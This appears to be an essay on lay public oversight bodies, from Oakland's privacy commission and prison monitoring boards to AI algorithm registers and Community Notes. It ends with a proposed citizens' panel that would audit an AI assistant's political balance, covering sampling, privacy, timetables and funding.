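Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a 2013 protest by residents against the city's plan for a centre that would combine feeds from cameras, licence-plate readers and other sensors. The city council limited the centre to the port in 2014, and in 2016 it created a permanent commission to advise it on privacy. The commission's nine members are unpaid and serve three-year terms. The mayor and the eight councillors each nominate one member.

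The commission is only partly a lay body, since the city looks for some members with experience in fields such as law, policing, auditing or computer security. It is still the closest of the five to a panel that monitors AI, because much of the technology it reviews uses software to recognise things or people.

A 2018 city ordinance gives the commission a role both before and after the city adopts a surveillance technology. A department that wants a new tool must write an assessment of its effects and a policy for its use, and submit both to the commission before the council votes. Once the tool is in use, the department must report on it every year, including how often staff used it, who received the data, what complaints came in and what it cost. The commission then advises the council whether to let the department keep using the tool, change the policy or end the tool's use.

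Few public bodies have such a clear link between choosing a rule and checking that it is followed. A commission that helped write a limit on how long police may keep licence-plate records can look a year later for evidence that the police obeyed it. However, it relies mostly on the department's own report. Its members have no right comparable to an IMB member's to walk in and look at whatever they like, so the commission may miss anything the department left out or didn't know about.

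In 2019 the council banned the city from using face recognition, as the commission had recommended. The commission has been less successful when the council and the police agree. In December 2025 councillors approved a contract for cameras from Flock Safety, which makes licence-plate readers, against the commission's advice. The ordinance ensures that the council hears the commission's advice in public before it decides, but councillors make the final decision. The commission also has no protected budget of its own and relies on city staff for support.

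### What the five have in common

The table compares the five bodies on features that might help a lay monitor to last.

| Body | Legal mandate | Right of access | Protected funding | Renewal of members | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Monitoring Boards | Yes, for local boards | Strong on paper, to places, prisoners and most records | No | Minister appoints for up to three years, with many vacancies | None in the Prison Rules, though ministers often reply |
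| Prince William Sound council | Yes, with a contract as well | To the terminal, under the contract | Yes, from the company it monitors | Local organisations choose directors | No duty to follow its advice |
| East Belgium's Citizens' Council | Yes | To parliament's answers, with no power to inspect services | Permanent secretariat, but very small | Lottery among former assembly members | Yes, for recommendations with enough support |
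| Social audits in Andhra Pradesh | Yes | Strong, to project records and sites | Partly, as a share of the scheme's spending | Staff train new village auditors | Officials answer at public hearings |
| Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission | Yes | Mainly to departments' reports | No | Mayor and councillors nominate for three years | Council must consider its advice but may reject it |

The legal mandate is the only feature that every body in the table has without a serious qualification. All five also have paid staff of some kind and a set way to replace people who leave. These features are less striking than the right to enter a prison, but they provide support that Scotland's volunteers lacked, such as someone to book rooms, train newcomers and keep track of what the last report said.

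Protected funding seems less essential to survival. The IMBs have lasted the longest without it, mainly because their members are unpaid. But relying on volunteers has left them with hundreds of vacancies and a workload that their own staff think is too heavy.

The bodies that lasted longest were not always the most influential. The IMBs date from the nineteenth century but report the same serious problems year after year. Oakland's commission was only three years old when the council adopted the ban on face recognition. Lasting a long time may even be a sign of weakness, because ministers have little reason to abolish a critic they can safely ignore. But the Prince William Sound council, which has enough money and expertise to cause real trouble for an oil company, has also lasted more than 35 years.

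The monitors' influence depended more on what they asked for. The authorities needed little money or effort to correct PAVA records and stop using hospital staff to serve removal papers. But a new prison kitchen is expensive, and rejecting the Flock cameras would have meant overruling the police.

### Bodies that did not last

A list of surviving bodies can mislead researchers about why they survived. Suppose a country creates 30 monitoring bodies by law and 10 without one, and half of each kind survive for 20 years. The law made no difference to survival, but a researcher who studies only the 20 survivors will find that 15 of them, or 75%, have a legal mandate, and may conclude that the mandate helped them last. The share is that high because 75% of the original 40 bodies had a mandate. To learn whether a feature helps, the researcher also needs to know how many bodies with that feature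 closed.

Community Health Councils are a good test because they closely resembled the prison boards. From 1974 every health district in England and Wales had one. Local authorities and voluntary groups chose most of the members, who served fixed terms. Councils could visit hospitals and demand information from the health authorities. They also had a power the prison boards lack: a health authority had to consult the council before closing a hospital, and if the council objected, the decision went to ministers.

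On the features in the table, these councils would have scored at least as well as the IMBs. They had a legal mandate, rights of access, regular renewal of members and paid staff. Their funding came through the health service, so it was no better protected than that of the IMBs. Yet in 2000 the government announced it would abolish them, and the English councils closed in 2003. Ministers cited their uneven performance, while supporters suspected the government wanted to get rid of awkward critics.

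England's replacements were even less stable. Patients' forums lasted until 2008 and Local Involvement Networks until 2013, when Healthwatch took over. In 2025 the government announced that it would abolish Healthwatch too. Each reorganisation kept some form of public involvement, but members had to learn a new structure and patients had to find out that it existed.

Wales kept its Community Health Councils until 2023, 20 years longer than England, although both countries' councils had started under the same law with much the same powers. The difference came from the governments above them, which the five features don't cover. India's social audits support this, since Andhra Pradesh and Rajasthan had very different audits under the same Act.

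The IMBs may soon stop being separate bodies as well. In April 2026 Inside Time reported that the government intended to merge them with the professional prisons inspectorate and the Lay Observers, volunteers who monitor court cells. The newspaper linked the plan to a wider review to save money on public bodies. The Ministry of Justice said the change would make oversight more consistent and effective, but it had not decided how much the new organisation would use volunteers.

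A merger could solve some of the boards' problems by giving volunteers better training, legal advice and support from full-time inspectors, who could in turn learn from people who visit every week. It could also reduce the volunteers to assistants who collect information for the professionals. Independent Monitoring Boards say they will work with the ministry to preserve the vital elements of their role. The boards' place in law gives them some protection, because the government needs new legislation to carry out the merger and had set no date for it. That gives members, prisoners and Parliament time to object. Members of a panel that a company had set up voluntarily would not have that time.

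## Lay oversight of AI systems after launch

No AI company has announced a standing lay body with the powers of a prison board, but several cities, platforms and non-profits have built parts of one. To monitor a system, lay people need to see how it behaves, judge whether that is acceptable and get a response from whoever controls it. Most schemes so far let them do one or two of these.

### What cities, platforms and non-profits have tried

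In September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public online registers of the algorithms they use. Each entry explains what the system does, what data it uses, how staff supervise it and whom to contact with questions. Amsterdam's first entries included software for checking parked cars and a model for ranking reports of illegal holiday lets. Helsinki's included chatbots that answer questions about parking and health services. New York's task force never obtained a list like this.

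A register describes a system but doesn't show how it behaves. A resident of Amsterdam could learn that a model ranks reports of illegal rentals, but not which addresses it ranked highly last month or how often it was wrong. Residents can send comments, but the registers don't oblige the cities to act on them.

There is little evidence about who uses the registers. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them in 2020 as a model for other cities. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers covered a few fairly harmless systems, left out more controversial ones and assumed an informed audience that might not exist. Neither side measured how many residents read the entries or whether a comment had ever changed a system. The most useful readers are probably journalists and campaigners, who can use an entry to work out which documents to request.

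Amsterdam involved lay people more directly in Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to check more closely for errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, and excluded nationality and gender. In early tests, it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so the developers reweighted the training data to reduce the gap.

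The city also consulted its Participation Council, a client council of about 15 people that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the model, partly because it treated people who asked for help as suspects. The city still ran a three-month pilot in 2023 on about 1,600 applications. In the pilot the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also did not clearly do better than the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

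The client council could judge the plan, but the pilot went ahead despite its objection. Once the system was live, the council had no way of seeing the bias, which appeared only in aggregate results. The city's analysts found it, but even if the model had been perfectly fair, their tests could not have settled the council's main question of whether the city should score welfare applicants at all.

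Community Notes, on the social network X, gives lay people more power over a much narrower matter. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its software predicts each rating with a formula that, slightly simplified, is

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

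The software estimates every term on the right from the pattern of ratings, without asking raters about their politics. A note generally needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to be published. Suppose the average is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and two groups have viewpoints of +1 and -1. A note with a helpfulness of 0.25 and a slant of 0.4 would get a rating of 0.85 from the first group and 0.05 from the second. X would not publish it, although the first group rates it highly. A note with a helpfulness of 0.45 and a slant of 0.05 would get 0.70 and 0.60, and X would publish it.

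Volunteers can see the posts, judge them and get a correction published without anyone's permission. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that once a note appeared, people reposted the post a little over 40% less. But X publishes only around one note in ten, and Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no sign that the scheme had reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, probably because notes arrived too late. The volunteers also correct only other users' posts, not X's own conduct, such as how its software decides which posts people see. Opponents would find it hardest to agree on the answers that matter most to the hypothetical panel, since those concern the most divisive topics.

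The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on the 2023 constitution, has built Weval, a website where anyone can write a test for AI models in ordinary language. Each test consists of questions and a description of what a good answer should contain. The site puts the questions to many models, uses other models to mark the answers and publishes the scores. A member of the disbanded panel could ask whether the country should admit more immigrants and require answers to give the main argument on each side at similar length. They could then repeat the test after every model update.

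Writing the test criteria lets lay people decide what counts as good behaviour, the judgement that expert tests most often lack. An AI grader still applies their criteria, so they would need to read some answers themselves to check its marking. The tests also can't show what happens in real conversations, and no developer has to respond to a bad score.

Only one of these schemes is meant to give a lay body continuing authority over an AI system, and it is still at an early stage. Researchers at New York University and partners in Malawi are building a service that lets people report crises by voice. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* explains that community governance councils are meant to oversee the service's data practices, model updates and deployment. The idea comes from research by the economist Elinor Ostrom on how communities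 manage shared fisheries and forests. If the councils work as planned, members will be able to see what is changing and refuse it, rather than only give advice.

The project's researchers acknowledge that travel, translation and payments to members cost more than a typical AI development budget allows. They also note that councils take time to decide, while an emergency service may need a fix within hours. Age, gender and ethnicity affect who speaks at meetings. A council that relies on a short-term grant may collapse when the money runs out. It is too early to say whether these councils will detect faults or get them corrected.

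### Three proposals for a larger public role

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power an AI company or government has handed to the public. At level 0, the company decides alone. At level 1, a public process informs the decision. At level 2, the process produces a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance. At level 3, the decision is binding if it is feasible. At level 4, the company commits in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition is met, such as the release of a new model. At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how these processes run.

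One company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might give the public no veto over release dates but binding power over a model's specification. A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a bad decision if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative.

The scale has a gap for monitoring because its levels measure power over decisions but not power to check them. The hypothetical company could reach level 3 by letting its panel write a binding rule, and then release a model that broke the rule every day. Ovadya and colleagues do treat accountability as a condition for success and imagine a democratic body overseeing a model specification. Their level 4 is also useful for monitoring, because a company that promises in advance to convene a panel can't wait until the results look good before convening it.

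Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a "Right to AI" whose fullest form could include citizens' assemblies that oversee deployment and audits. They acknowledge that this form would need strong institutional support, technical expertise and ways to resolve conflicts.

In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, published a more practical plan, *The Federal Government Should Pilot a Decision Subject Representative Program* (Lenhart, 2026). It proposes that US agencies recruit people affected by AI decisions about jobs, housing, loans or schooling. These representatives would advise the General Services Administration, which buys systems for the government, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which drafts technical standards. Congress could add similar roles to new laws.

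The model for this oversight is the Patient Representative Program at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. After AIDS patients campaigned for a say in drug testing, the first patient representative joined an FDA advisory committee in 1993. The FDA now has more than 200 representatives. It trains them, covers their travel and lost pay, and usually appoints them as temporary government employees. They gain access to confidential information, according to the FDA's *About the FDA Patient Representative Program*. They advise on how much risk patients will accept, what counts as harm, and reports of harm once a drug is in use.

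Lenhart compares the last of these tasks to deciding what counts as an AI incident and how people should report it. The General Services Administration also has instructions to monitor the performance of the high-impact systems it buys, and the representatives would advise on that. They could help judge a system in use, with better information than Amsterdam's client council had, but they could not make an agency reply to their advice. FDA representatives have complained that they don't know whether they influence decisions.

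Lenhart thinks representatives would be most useful for systems with a definite purpose and setting. For example, people whom screening software has rejected for a job have relevant experience of it. It is harder to say who has relevant experience of an assistant that millions of people ask about all kinds of things.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a worldwide consultation in three stages. AI models would first interview huge numbers of people about what they want from AI. Online discussions would follow, and local and national assemblies would then lead to a global one. The plan would produce a constitution for AI but includes no lay check on whether models follow it.

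A second essay, written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, comes closer to monitoring. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) starts from recent statements by heads of AI companies that development should slow down, and compares their problem to a stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if everyone keeps to the hunt, but any of them may settle for a hare if they think the others will. Each company and each government would likewise prefer a shared slowdown but fears being the only one to keep to it.

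Landemore and Tang argue that rivals need proof that the others are keeping their word, and a witness they all trust. Outside evaluators can supply some proof, but a rival has little reason to trust them if the companies choose them and set the risk limits they apply. Landemore and Tang favour a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments.

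The members would still depend on specialists to look inside the models, so their advantage would be their independence. That is a reasonable division of labour, but the independence would be difficult to achieve. Someone has to run the lottery in each country, and a government that suspects a rival's evaluators may also suspect a rival's randomly chosen citizens. The assembly would also check the pace of development, which it could hardly judge by reading conversations.

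### The outside audits due by the end of 2026

The US government has meanwhile arranged a different kind of check. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls on their models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

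None of the four layers includes lay people, and the later timetable doesn't add any. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies have promised. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no means of enforcement. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects more broadly that a few executives and officials are making these choices without being accountable to the public.

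The audits may still be valuable. They concern dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, where a panel of residents would have little to contribute. But an auditor who reports to a company's board committee gives the public nothing to judge. Political balance also isn't among the risks the accord lists.

The accord is also vague about who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint is fair. Stricter rules would probably prevent lay people from acting as auditors, but auditors could still prepare evidence for a separate lay panel, which is a better use of both groups.

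### A standing panel for the political-questions rule

The design below illustrates how the pieces described so far could be combined for the rule that an assistant should present both sides of a contested political question. Many parts of the design have precedents, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

The company would begin with one country and appoint 100 people by lottery, balanced by age, region, education and political leaning. Members would serve 18-month terms, as in East Belgium, with a third of the seats refilled every six months. If members dropped out at the rate seen in Scotland, about 8% a quarter, the organisers would need to recruit about 39 people every six months instead of 33. The organisers would exclude anyone with a financial interest in an AI company, as the Prison Rules exclude people with an interest in a prison's contracts.

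A small independent secretariat would run the lottery and keep the records. It could also ask a few of the original panellists to explain to the new members what they meant by the rule.

Starting with one country puts off the problem of global representation. If an organiser chose 100 people at random from around the world, about 18 would live in India and four in the United States. Those four would be the only members likely to know whether an answer about American immigration policy had left out an important view. Choosing members in proportion to the assistant's users would instead favour rich countries with good internet access. Separate national panels using the same method would handle local politics better, though people in countries without a panel would have to wait for one. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out a range of designs for involving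 people affected by AI in decisions worldwide, so a single assembly is not the only option.

#### What the members would read

The panel needs both real conversations and pairs of test questions written from opposing political positions. It needs the pairs to compare the two sides, because the company can't always tell a user's politics from a conversation and shouldn't try to find out.

An outside auditor would draw 300 political conversations at random, enough for a 95% chance of including at least one breach if 1% of conversations break the rule. To compare the two sides, the auditor would need about 550 answers for each, and somewhat more if readers make mistakes. That would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the earlier example, between 4% of answers for one side and 8% for the other.

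If three members read each of the 1,400 items, each member reads 42. At three minutes per item, that takes about two hours, and members can do it at home on a secure website.

Having three readers for each item also protects the panel against individual mistakes. Suppose each reader catches 80% of real breaches but also objects to 10% of acceptable answers. If an item counts as doubtful when at least two readers object, the panel will catch about 90% of breaches and wrongly flag fewer than 3% of acceptable answers. This works only if readers make different mistakes. Three people with the same politics may all overlook the same missing argument, so each group should include members from both sides.

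With failure rates like those in the example, the readers would flag roughly 100 items. The whole panel could then meet for a weekend in ten groups, each discussing about ten items, so that members' time goes to the difficult cases.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than workload. The company would have to tell users about the scheme and let them refuse. Software, and then a trained person, would remove names, addresses and other identifying details, and panel members could not copy what they read. But a question about immigration may contain the story of someone's own asylum hearing, which a neighbour could recognise without a name. The auditor could show the panel only the political part of such a conversation or leave out the whole conversation. If the auditor leaves out many, the sample will contain too few of immigrants' own questions, so the verdict should include the number removed and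 the reasons.

The least tested part of the design is a company letting randomly chosen citizens read random samples of its customers' conversations. This would go further than any of its partial precedents. WildChat, a research collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, came from people who agreed to share them in return for free use. OpenAI has estimated political bias from real traffic, but a model did the grading. Prison monitors read confidential records, but the people in those records have far less choice about being monitored than AI users do.

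Panel members must also see the instructions behind an answer, and a business customer may reasonably regard its instructions as confidential. The FDA already gives patient representatives confidential information about medicines, and Amsterdam's standard contracts require suppliers to explain their algorithms to the city. Panel members could likewise sign a confidentiality agreement that lets them publish that an instruction caused a one-sided answer, but not the instruction itself. An independent referee, not the company, should settle disputes over what is secret.

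#### When the panel would meet

A new model, a revised rule or a serious incident would each require a meeting. This requirement borrows from level 4 of the scale by Ovadya and colleagues, in which the company commits itself beforehand. Oakland's commission similarly reviews a surveillance tool when a department wants to adopt it and every year afterwards.

If the panel met for every change of model, however, it would have to meet about once every three weeks, judging by OpenAI's release notes, and could hardly keep up. The auditor could instead put the same questions to the old and new versions and call a meeting only if the answers differed by more than a threshold set by the panel, not the company. The panel would still meet at least twice a year, since a series of small changes could add up to a large one.

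An incident might be a fault that makes the assistant drop one side of an argument in thousands of conversations just before an election. The company should correct such a fault at once, without waiting for a hundred people to meet. The panel could take on two tasks that *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests an assembly can do: agreeing limits in advance for officials to follow in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

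The company might prefer not to call something an incident, so the secretariat should also be able to declare one, based on complaints, press reports or the auditor's tests. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the US government's AI task force has told companies to report incidents. That instruction was about models behaving dangerously, so a one-sided answer about immigration would probably not qualify.

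#### The verdict and the company's reply

A meeting prompted by a new model might run as follows.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company releases the model, and the auditor compares it with the old one |
| 3 | The auditor finds a large difference, and the secretariat calls a meeting |
| 4 to 17 | The auditor draws the sample and removes personal details |
| 18 to 31 | Members read their share at home |
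| 32 and 33 | Members question the company and outside critics, discuss the doubtful answers and vote |
| 40 | The panel publishes its verdict |
| 70 | The company's reply is due |

In the week before publication, the company could correct factual errors and point out confidential information, but it could not ask for a more favorable conclusion. The verdict would give the share of answers that broke the rule, with a margin of error. It would list results separately for each political side, for default settings and customers' instructions, and for the old and new versions. It would also record minority opinions. Members would say separately whether the rule still seemed right.

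The company would then have 30 days to say what it would correct and when, or to explain why it would not. Scotland's government had six months to respond to its climate assembly, which would be far too long here. A closer precedent for the deadline is the Oversight Board that Meta set up in 2020 to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta agreed to carry out the board's rulings on particular posts and to reply publicly to its policy recommendations within 60 days. The board's members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians, so it is not a precedent for lay membership.

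Even this timetable is slow for software. At the pace in OpenAI's release notes, the company would have changed its models about three more times by day 70, and it could truthfully reply that the version the panel judged no longer existed. The company would therefore have to run the panel's test questions on the current version and include the results in its reply. The verdict would still apply if the fault remained.

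A company willing to do more than reply could agree in advance to correct the fault before its next release whenever the breach rate exceeded, say, 5%. The agreement would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and the auditor would have to confirm that each use of it was genuine. No law currently makes a regulator responsible for ordering corrections under the political-questions rule.

#### Who would pay

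Paying members about $167 a weekend, as Snohomish County's organisers did, would cost roughly $67,000 a year for four meetings. The secretariat, the auditor and the privacy checks would cost much more. The total might be one or two million dollars a year, though this is a guess. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford that for one country, and probably for 20. Even local councils are expensive for the Malawi project.

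The company should not be able to cut off the panel's funding after an unwelcome verdict. Meta funded its Oversight Board through a trust from which it can't withdraw the money, and the Alaskan council has a long-term contract. Either arrangement would suit a panel that a company set up voluntarily, but trustees can't make the company hand over conversations if it later changes its mind. The contract would need to guarantee access to conversations as well as funding, or a law would have to require that access.
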